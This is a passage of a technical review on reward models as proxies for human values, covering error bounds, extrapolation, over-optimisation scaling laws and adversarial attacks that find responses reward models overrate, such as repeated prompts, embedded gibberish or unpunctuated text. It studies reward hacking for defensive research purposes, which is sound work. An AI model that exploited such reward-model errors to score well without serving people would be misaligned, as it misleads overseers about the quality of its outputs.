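The best reply to Steiner's argument is that many unfamiliar options have an obvious value. Nobody has lived on an Earth without atmospheric oxygen, yet practically everyone would agree that removing it would be a disaster. Any reasonable extension of human values would rate that option very low. A proxy that rates it highest is wrong in an ordinary sense, even if people's values are unclear about other unfamiliar options.

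Accuracy everywhere may therefore be impossible even in principle, but large errors can still do harm. A weaker, one-sided requirement remains: the proxy should not give a high score to any reachable option that is bad under every reasonable extension. This requirement resembles Langlois's limit on overestimates and applies where nobody has collected data.

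## Whether data can secure a bound everywhere

A limit on overestimates has to hold even for options that nobody has tested, such as an Earth without oxygen. Data can sometimes establish such a limit, but only with an assumption about how f and g behave between the sampled points, because without one the functions could take any value there. The simplest such assumption limits how steep the two functions are.

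### A guarantee from limited steepness

The catastrophic proxies of Cross and colleagues can pass any test that tolerates exceptions because their spikes can be as thin as needed. Suppose instead that each option is a point in [0, 1]^n and that neither f nor g changes by more than K per unit of distance. (K here denotes steepness, not a density ratio.) The distance between two options is the largest difference in any coordinate. Suppose also that the proxy has passed the usual test with uniform sampling, so its error exceeds the tolerance α on a share of the options smaller than β. How large can the error be at the worst option?

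1. Let x₀ be an option where the error is α + t, with t above zero.
2. The gap between f and g changes by at most 2K per unit of distance, so it stays above α at every option closer to x₀ than r = t/(2K).
3. These options fill a volume of at least r^n, even if x₀ is in a corner of the cube.
4. They are all exceptions, so r^n < β, which means that t < 2Kβ^(1/n).

The largest error is therefore at most

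α + 2Kβ^(1/n).

This bound is uniform, so by the 2ε argument, maximising the proxy loses at most 2α + 4Kβ^(1/n). The bound is close to the best possible, because a pyramid-shaped error in one corner of the cube can reach it.

The bound's usefulness depends almost entirely on the number of dimensions. The table takes K = 10. Its last column uses the rule that if m random tests produce no exceptions, the exception rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence.

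| Dimensions n | Added term 2Kβ^(1/n) for β = 10⁻⁴ | β that brings it down to 0.1 | Random tests needed to show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 600 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 120,000 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 10¹² |
| 10 | 8.0 | 10⁻²³ | 3 × 10²³ |
| 100 | 18 | 10⁻²³⁰ | 4 × 10²³⁰ |

If f and g run from 0 to 1, no error can exceed 1, so an added term of 3.2 or 18 makes the bound useless. The terms are this large because volume shrinks so quickly with dimension. A cube with sides of 0.1 fills a tenth of the interval when n = 1 but only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space when n = 100. In 100 dimensions, an error can slope gently and be wide in every direction and still be almost impossible to detect with random tests.

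The assumption is also harder to justify for f than for g. Developers can build g as a network whose slope stays below a chosen limit, but they can't impose such a limit on f, which reflects what people value. Changing "take two tablets" to "take twenty tablets" alters a single word and may make good advice fatal. For f to change gradually, the measure of distance would have to put these two responses far apart, and finding such a measure requires already knowing a good deal about f.

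### How many samples uniform accuracy takes

The calculation above concerns testing a finished proxy. Learning one that is accurate everywhere is no easier. Berner and colleagues, whose proof about narrow bumps came up earlier, suppose that the true function is itself a neural network made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network has n inputs, L layers and at most 3n units per layer, and no weight is larger than c. To reconstruct every such function to within 1/1024 at every point, a learner needs at least

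2^n · c^(nL) · (3n)^(n(L−2))

samples. For 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of at most 2, this comes to about 10¹⁶⁰, while the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. If a small mean squared error is enough, the number of samples grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

The lower bound also holds for learners that choose each sample point after seeing the values at all earlier ones, because samples that miss a narrow bump give no hint about where it is.

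Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound, by an argument much like the steepness calculation. A network with limited weights has limited steepness, so a learner can sample the function on a fine enough grid and interpolate between the points. But with 15 inputs, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of grid points by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000.

These worst-case results show that every learning method fails on some network in the class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether they also fail on typical networks. Other classes of functions are much easier to learn. For example, m samples determine a polynomial in one variable exactly if its degree is below m. The difficulty comes from knowing only that the true function is some network of a given size, which is roughly all that somebody knows when fitting a reward model to human judgements.

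Smoothness helps more than a mere limit on slope. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, studies noisy samples of a function with roughly s well-behaved derivatives. With m samples, the largest error of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to

m^(−s/(2s+n)),

apart from logarithmic factors. If s = 1 and n = 1, halving the error takes eight times as much data. With s = 1 and n = 100 it takes 2¹⁰², or about 5 × 10³⁰, times as much. With s = 50 and n = 100, the factor is back down to 16. Whether human values have 50 well-behaved derivatives in any useful set of coordinates is anyone's guess, and the example of the tablets suggests that they don't.

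Imaizumi also gives a training method that reaches this rate. Ordinary adversarial training finds the point near each training example where the network's error seems largest, and reduces the error there. In regression, this can leave an error that no amount of data removes, because the prediction at the shifted point is compared with the label of the original point. The corrected method first estimates the label at the shifted point, for instance by averaging nearby labels.

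The theorem assumes that the sampling density is above some fixed positive number everywhere. It would therefore apply to a thermostat with a few samples at 90 degrees, but not to the installer's thermostat, which had none above 70. All the results so far describe how slowly errors shrink when data arrive from everywhere, and none covers a region that the data never reach.

#### Checking every option

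When there are few enough options, developers can score them all. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) does this for one-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It ranks every token in the vocabulary by score, about 256,000 tokens for reward models based on Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3.

Maximising the proxy picks the top of such a list, so a person need only inspect the entries near the top, rather than all 256,000 tokens, and know that some good answer is not far below them. This would secure the limit on overestimates for one prompt and one-token answers. But there are about 66 billion two-token answers and 17 quadrillion three-token ones, so the method stops working long before answers are a sentence long.

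### What networks predict far from their data

Whether an error bound holds in regions without data depends on how the fitted function extrapolates. A neural network could in principle produce any values there, but training by gradient descent tends to make it extrapolate in fairly regular ways.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained simple ReLU networks on various curved functions and examined their predictions outside the training range. The predictions became straight lines almost immediately along any direction away from the origin, with a linear fit explaining more than 99% of their variation. They proved that this happens for extremely wide two-layer networks, and observed the same behaviour in experiments with networks of other depths and widths.

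Such a network gets curved functions wrong outside the data, even simple ones such as squares and cosines. It can get a linear function right everywhere if the training data extend in all directions. When the experimenters held one input constant or allowed only positive values, predictions elsewhere were much worse. The same can happen when features always occur together, as when every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert.

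#### When linear growth is dangerous

Suppose the options run from 0 to 20 and the true value is f(x) = x(10 − x)/25, which peaks at 1 when x = 5 and falls to −8 at x = 20. A network fits f perfectly within the sampled range, and its output continues in a straight line beyond that range.

| Sampled range | Proxy score at x = 20 | Largest error | Option with the highest proxy score | Its true value |
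|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 2.24 | 10.2 | 20 | −8 |
| 0 to 6 | −0.16 | 7.8 | 5 | 1 |

The two proxies' largest errors are similar, and both are overestimates, but only the proxy in the first row leads to a disaster. In the second row, the data extend just past the peak, so the line slopes downwards and the proxy scores the terrible option below the best one. A large error outside the data harms a maximiser only if it raises some bad option's score above those of the best options inside the data.

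A few samples beyond the peak solve the problem here, but with 100 inputs there are at least 200 directions to check, two for each input. If the approximation still slopes upwards at the edge of the data in even one of them, an optimiser will follow that direction as far as it can.

Linear growth also explains a well-known kind of overconfidence in classifiers. A classifier converts its class scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. If two scores grow linearly at different rates, the difference between them grows without limit, so the probability of one class approaches 100% as inputs move farther from the training data.

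#### Return to a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks' predictions moved closer to a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often the best guess possible without seeing the input, such as the average label. The experiments used image and text models trained on eight datasets and tested on shifted inputs, such as sketches in place of photographs.

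Kang and colleagues' explanation is that the layers of a trained network respond strongly to only a few patterns. Unfamiliar inputs mostly lack these patterns, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the network's fixed terms, or biases, dominate the output. This is compatible with straight-line growth because Xu and colleagues scaled inputs up along a fixed direction, whereas Kang and colleagues changed the content of images while keeping their brightness ordinary.

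When a model's reward predictions return to a constant on unfamiliar inputs, an agent that maximises them can become cautious. In one experiment, an agent earned 1 for classifying an image correctly, lost 4 for a mistake and got 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. As the experimenters added noise to the images, the predicted reward for naming any class fell towards −3.5, so the agent declined more often, while an ordinary classifier trained on the same images never declined.

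Reward models in RLHF may not share this caution. The experiment used numerical rewards, which determine a best constant prediction. Reward models learn from comparisons, and under the Bradley–Terry model any constant score predicts a 50% chance that either response in a pair is preferred. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether an unfamiliar response will score below or above familiar good ones.

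Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. In one, they altered images of digits to mislead a classifier, and its predictions moved away from the constant while the signal inside the network grew stronger. They suggest that the search for misleading images had found inputs aligned with the patterns to which the layers respond. A maximiser also searches for inputs with extreme outputs, so reassuring results on naturally unusual inputs may be weak evidence about the inputs it would select.

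In the other exception, a model that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as speckled noise was added. The experimenters think it may have learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The predictions drifted in one direction without any search, because a feature that was informative in the data still affected them outside it.

### Current reward models outside their data

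The experiments above used small networks, mostly on images. Recent work on reward models has found the dangerous kind of error in practice. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between its accuracy at predicting preferences on the responses that produced the training data and its accuracy on the optimised policy's responses.

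Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for responses where this gap is large. They took three reward models then among the best on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, and trained a language model to attack each one. The attacker was rewarded when the target model scored its response above the average ordinary response while a second reward model scored it very low. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's response above an alternative that a judge preferred.

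| Target | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge | A kind of response it overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Text without punctuation |

The low figure of 24% may partly reflect errors by the judge, since Bukharin and colleagues note that a language model can misjudge the same responses. The human figures come from 50 examples per method. Even so, they leave little doubt that all three models greatly overrated some responses, and the largest model was about as easy to attack as the middle one. The weaknesses mostly differed between models, which suggests that they arose by chance in training and not from a shared error about what people want.

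Reward models for robots have a more systematic problem, which the thermostat's line also had. *Position* (2026), a paper on the data such models need, reports that all the models it tested gave rising scores throughout a video, even in frames where the robot was failing. It suggests that the models rely on signs of progress because these accompany success in their training data, which contains few explicit failures.

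Hand-written criteria don't remove the gap. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains language models on scores from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and tests them on a different set of tasks. In a medical example, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

### Errors in the model of human behaviour

So far, a sample has meant the true value of some option, perhaps with noise. In practice, developers infer f from people's choices, comparisons or demonstrations, using a model of how people with given values behave, such as the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model is wrong, unlimited data may lead to the wrong f even at the sampled points.

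Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how wrong the inferred reward can be when the human model is almost right. They describe a reward function by a list of parameters θ, and measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence between how people really act and how the model predicts they act. Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, the inferred θ can be badly wrong even if the model's error is tiny. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible human whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred θ exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate values of θ.

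In one of their examples, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. If θ is near 0 she prefers low numbers, and if θ is near 1 she prefers high ones. She picks 0.9. Under the assumed model, this suggests that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number within a tiny window around 0.9. If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, this changes their behaviour by a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. Yet anyone who picks a number in that window almost certainly has θ below 0.001, not close to 1.

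This is the same problem as the thin spike, but in the model of the human instead of the reward. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice, for good reasons. The habit has to coincide exactly with the observed action, and even people who have it would pick a number in the window less than once in 1,000 choices.

#### When small modelling errors stay small

Their second theorem gives a condition that rules such habits out. For each action, take the logarithm of its probability and consider how it changes with θ. If this curve always bends downwards by at least some amount c, it has a single peak, and a small change in the probabilities can't move the peak far. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

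(2/c) · (average KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour).

With c = 1, a divergence of 0.013 nats would allow a typical error of at most 0.16 in θ. This limit doesn't apply to the strange habit, because the habit makes the probability jump by a factor of a billion at θ = 0.001. The condition requires, roughly, that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues expect many ordinary biases to satisfy this condition, but they describe a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

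They then apply the theorem to a person who misjudges how the world responds to actions. If Δ is the largest error in the person's beliefs about what happens next, the divergence is at most 2·|A|·R·Δ/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 80,000·Δ. The theorem guarantees that the error in θ goes to zero as the human model improves, but for long-term decisions the model would have to be extremely accurate before the bound was tight enough to be informative.

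The experiments are more encouraging than this figure. In three small grid worlds and a simulated moon landing, the error in the reward grew gradually with the error in the human model. Hong and colleagues found the same when they recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad, and a model closer to how they played always gave a better estimate of the reward.

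But in every experiment by Hong and colleagues, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The inferred function could misplace the pad, but it could not develop an additional false peak somewhere else. The results are good evidence that ordinary human biases don't ruin inference when the form of the reward is known, but little evidence about reward models with billions of parameters. Hong and colleagues also note that a small error in the reward parameter θ may still cause a large loss, since some environments amplify slight disagreements between reward functions.

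### What could make a bound achievable

The pessimistic results assume high dimension, little structure and random sampling. There are several ways in which real problems might be easier.

#### Structure

If f and g depend on only three features of an option, then n is 3 in the steepness bound, even if the option has many other details. With K = 10, an exception rate of 10⁻⁶ brings the added term down to 0.2, as long as the test covers the possible combinations of features evenly. But both functions must depend only on these features. Nemotron 340B gave higher scores when punctuation was absent, so its score depended on at least one feature that people presumably did not care about.

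The data may lie near a low-dimensional surface within a larger space, as natural text probably does among all strings of characters. This makes f easier to learn on the surface, but an optimiser that can produce any string can leave the surface.

Assumptions about preferences can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares two ways of estimating people's preferences among N responses, given the same number of annotations per pair: estimating each pair separately, or giving each response a single score. If people's preferences really follow such scores, the scoring method's bound on the largest error is smaller by a factor of about √N (10 for 100 responses), because each score draws on every comparison that includes that response. Scoring reduces the effect of noise in the comparisons, but every response still has to appear in them.

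#### Simplicity

Gradient descent seems to favour simple functions, which would make thin spikes in regions without data unlikely. The straight lines that Xu and colleagues found support this, since nothing in the data prevented the networks from producing spikes. But a preference for simplicity helps only if the true function is simple in the same way. A straight line is the simplest continuation of the thermostat's data, and optimising it leads to unbearable heat. Large models can also have odd peaks despite this preference, as shown by the gibberish that scored well with Llama-Nemotron.

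#### Labels where the proxy is high

Adaptive sampling can't guarantee accuracy everywhere, but a maximiser doesn't need that. Suppose developers find the option x̂ with the highest proxy score, ask people for its true value, correct the proxy if it is off by more than α, and repeat. When they reach an x̂ that needs no correction,

f(x̂) ≥ g(x̂) − α ≥ g(x*) − α ≥ f(x*) − α − u,

where u is the amount by which the proxy underrates the best option x*. The regret is then at most α + u, even if the proxy still overrates countless lower-scoring options. In the example with 1,000 options and one misjudged option, a single label is enough, far fewer than random checks would need.

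The difficulty is that the procedure may take many rounds. Correcting one point of proxy B's spike leaves the points beside it wrong, so each correction has to carry over to similar options. A language model's reward may also have an enormous number of false peaks of different kinds, like the answer styles that Fluri and colleagues describe. The procedure also needs people who can recognise bad options and an optimiser at least as thorough as the one the developers will use.

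One way to collect less new data is to reuse old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bounds the error of a method that uses importance weighting, which gives more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to write. Weighting corrects for responses that are too rare in the data, but not for those that are absent.

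#### Training on attacks

Bukharin and colleagues tested a version of the labelling procedure that needs no new human labels. They assumed that a response is bad if the target scores it highly and the second reward model scores it very low, and they paired each such response with an ordinary one marked as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

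Language models trained on the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. Yet its overall accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary comparisons, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark barely reflected how much safer the new reward model was to optimise.

This is probably the best practical evidence that targeted data help, but it falls well short of a uniform bound. The final reward model resisted one kind of attacker, but another might have succeeded. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, and it only delayed the point at which optimisation became harmful.

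#### Uncertainty estimates

The attack uses disagreement between reward models as a sign of error, and a pessimistic method could subtract the same disagreement from the score. Bukharin and colleagues tested how well disagreement predicts quality, treating a larger reward model's scores as the truth. Among ordinary responses, disagreement between two reward models was almost uncorrelated with quality (−0.05). Among the attacker's responses, where disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore useful for detecting extreme cases, but much less useful for making fine adjustments to every score.

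It also misses any error that the models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If the installer fitted five lines to the occupants' answers, each using a different set of winter days, all five would slope upwards, and the small differences between their slopes would not show that 90 degrees is too hot.

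## Whether real searches find the errors

A reward model can greatly overrate some responses without doing harm, as long as no search finds them. Whether a search finds them depends on how rare they are, how many responses it examines, and how it chooses which to examine.

### How far a search reaches

The simplest search is best-of-n sampling. The system draws n responses from a starting distribution D, scores each one with the proxy g, and returns the one with the highest score. If the overrated responses have a total probability p under D, the chance of drawing at least one of them is

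1 − (1 − p)^n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n and D is ln n − (n − 1)/n if no two responses have the same score. In the table, p = 10⁻⁶.

| Number of draws n | Chance of drawing an overrated response | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0016% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 5.8% | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 12.8 |

A 0.1% chance per prompt of returning an overrated response still matters when there are many prompts. A service that uses best-of-1,000 on 10,000 prompts would return about ten such responses on average.

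Other kinds of search depend much less on D. A gradient search starts from one option and repeatedly changes it in whatever direction raises the score. The token-changing search by Kwa and colleagues found a sequence that would take around 10^582 random samples from the chat model, on average, to produce once. Tree search, which Go programs use, looks several moves ahead along the most promising lines, so it also reaches positions that random play would almost never produce.

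However, a gradient search finds an error only if the surrounding scores slope up towards it, as they do when a thermostat's proxy always scores warmer temperatures higher. On proxy B, a gradient search that starts at x = 0.5 climbs steadily to x = 1, the best option, and misses the narrow spike near x = 0. Sampling doesn't need a slope, but it has to draw enough options to be likely to hit the error. Best-of-10,000 has about a 39% chance of drawing an option high enough on the spike to outscore every option off it.

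Reinforcement learning lies somewhere between the two. A language model trained this way learns only from responses it has written, so training can't directly reinforce one it never writes. But each update changes what the model writes next, and a one-in-a-million behaviour can become the usual one if its odds double twenty times.

### Reward models tested against a known truth

To find out when a search starts to do harm, we need to know the true value of the responses it selects, but human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true function f. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons,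 optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

d · (α − β·d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

d · (α − β·ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which means a later and higher peak.

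Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula. Best-of-16 then gains 0.99, the gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 draws, and best-of-60,000 gains 1.16. The gain would not return to zero until about 200 billion draws. With these made-up constants, over-optimisation by sampling occurs but is mild at any practical n.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then successfully predicted the results for 60,000. They acknowledge that their formula for reinforcement learning is probably wrong very close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite.

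#### Comparing the two methods

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or harm. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by proxy score instead, the results looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised, because a language model can drift a long way in directions that don't affect the reward, or make a small change that affects it a lot.

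A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The larger model gained less from optimisation but started from a higher score. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much more capable models. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for a system that can deliberately manipulate its proxy.

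#### What caused the fall

Regressional Goodhart alone does not explain these curves. If the true value and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score comes with

Var(f) / (Var(f) + Var(noise))

extra points of true value on average. This fraction is always positive, but the gold score eventually fell. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

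This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the curves and did not check how far the overrated responses were from the data. Two features of the experiment support it. Every label favoured the response with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no random mistakes. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

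The same gold model supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment rules out a wrong objective. In practice, developers also face a gap between what people choose in a comparison and what they want. Gao and colleagues call the absence of this gap from their experiment the main limitation of their work.

#### Retraining the proxy along the way

Developers can collect new comparisons during training and fit a new proxy to them. Suppose they do this in k equal rounds, the constants stay the same in each round, and the distances d add up. The formula for reinforcement learning then gives an extra gain of

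β · d · ln k.

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, so each additional round helps less than the one before. In this calculation, retraining reduces the loss that β describes, which Gao and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar responses, but not the loss from noise.

### More data and newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. If the developers have M comparisons, the average gain over the starting model is at most

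σ · √(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2sM)}),

where s is the share of all responses that are relevant to a particular prompt.

The second term in the minimum comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. A search can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among those 2M, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. With s = 1, the gain is at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by 37%.

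Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the proxy is the best estimate given the data, their model predicts that optimising beyond this limit wastes effort but does no harm. Such a proxy gives every response outside the data the average score, so maximising the proxy does not favour those responses. With real reward models, the harm comes from extrapolating beyond the data.

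Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold gain that best-of-n achieved. The logarithm itself explained 99.0%, so these data can't distinguish between the two. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The results were similar when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

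They also tested the Boltzmann formula, but on the same 8,192 responses. A region with a probability of one in a million would appear in a pool of that size less than 1% of the time. The experiments therefore show how more data reduces errors on the kind of responses the starting model usually writes, but they provide little evidence about a search that moves beyond those responses.

#### Training without a separate reward model

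Some methods train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds over-optimisation in these methods too. When GPT-4 judged the responses instead of a gold model, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. Correcting the objective for response length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length when they extrapolated, which again suggests a relation that holds in the data but fails outside them.

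Some errors can be found without an unusual search. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This looks more like a wrong objective than a rare error, since chat models apologise often enough for ordinary sampling to produce examples. More such samples would help only if people's comparisons showed that the apologies did not improve the responses.

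*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls the rise and fall in quality remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. The pattern is common, but some experiments with the same basic design have found little or no fall.

### Does accuracy on held-out comparisons predict the result?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training. If this accuracy predicted how good the optimised language model would be, they could reject dangerous reward models before using them. Several studies have tested whether it does, and the results depend heavily on the optimisation method.

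#### When the errors are noise

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true function and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain from optimising the proxy with the gain from optimising the true function.

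In theory, noise of this kind should make accuracy very informative. If f and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the accuracy on random pairs determines what fraction of an increase in proxy score is real:

| Accuracy on random pairs | Share of the proxy gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% |

In practice the relation between accuracy and the final result was looser, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy led to quite different results. With one reward model as the true function, the true score hardly fell as best-of-n became stronger, but with another it fell noticeably for almost every proxy. Wen and colleagues think that ordinary noise dominated in the first case and that the second involved other forms of Goodhart's law.

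In the first case, strong optimisation did little harm, so an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a peak and then a fall at the widths people test.

Wen and colleagues also looked at which comparisons give the best predictions. Testing whether the proxy could tell middling responses from poor ones was most useful for best-of-n, while testing whether it could tell very good responses from middling ones was more useful for reinforcement learning. This makes sense because stronger optimisation leaves the proxy to choose among better responses. Collecting more responses per prompt improved the predictions slightly.

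#### A good guide to narrow searches

*RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly tests whether reward models can pick the one correct response out of four. The paper also used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on tasks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average performance on these tasks. Many of the tasks have checkable answers, so this result doesn't depend on a gold reward model.

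But best-of-16 is a very narrow search, with only a 0.0016% chance per prompt of sampling a response from a region whose probability is one in a million. The study is therefore good evidence that accuracy predicts performance when the search stays among ordinary responses, but it provides almost no evidence about rare errors.

The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning. In tests of 17 reward models, benchmark scores roughly identified the worst ones, but models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some high-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement, mainly when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* therefore recommends copying a successful reward model's training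 recipe instead of using the finished model.

The difference in prompts suggests a lack of relevant data. The difference in base models is harder to interpret, because it might cause errors on the responses that the language model writes or only make training less efficient.

#### Accurate but slow

Reinforcement learning can fail to improve a model even when the proxy ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to low variance in the proxy's scores for the model's usual responses. Standard training methods make a response more common according to how far its score exceeds the average, so if all the common responses have almost the same score, the model hardly changes.

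They prove that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit is ten times longer. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true reward function and trained five proxies on comparisons. They varied how many comparisons came from the language model they meant to improve and took the rest from a public dataset. They also built a proxy that ranked perfectly but compressed the differences between scores. The table omits two of the five trained proxies.

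| Function used for training | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all data from the model | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, half from the model | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, none from the model | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True function | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

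The perfectly accurate proxy with compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the proxies worked better than training on the true function. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores, but −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset.

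These negative correlations depend partly on the choice of reward models, since the perfect ones had low variance. They aren't evidence that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect proxies, and in some cases could fall. A short run mostly measures how quickly the policy learns from a proxy, while a longer run gives the optimiser time to find the proxy's errors.

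In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, proxies that were accurate on the public dataset but not on the model's own responses gave a poor training signal and tended to cause reward hacking. These proxies failed where they had little data, even though that region is what the language model normally writes. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the optimised model's own responses, perhaps because the studies were designed differently. The random label reversals used by Wen and colleagues cause errors everywhere, so the errors show up on any test set, whereas the proxies of Razin and colleagues differed in where their data came from.

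#### A more accurate judge that trains worse writers

Recent reward models often generate a written verdict instead of a number. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared two kinds of these models for creative writing, one that only names the better of two stories and one that writes out its reasoning first. A gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on votes for stories on Reddit, supplied the labels and judged the final stories.

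The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs than the judges that gave only an answer, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet the answer-only judges produced writers with a higher peak rating from the gold model in seven of eight matched comparisons, and the estimated advantage was clearly above zero in five of the eight. After the peak, story ratings also fell further under the reasoning judges, by an average of 130 points compared with 60, on a scale like the one used to rate chess players.

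A reasoning judge saved partway through its own training trained a better writer than the finished version did, even though the earlier version was less accurate (79.2% against 82.3%).

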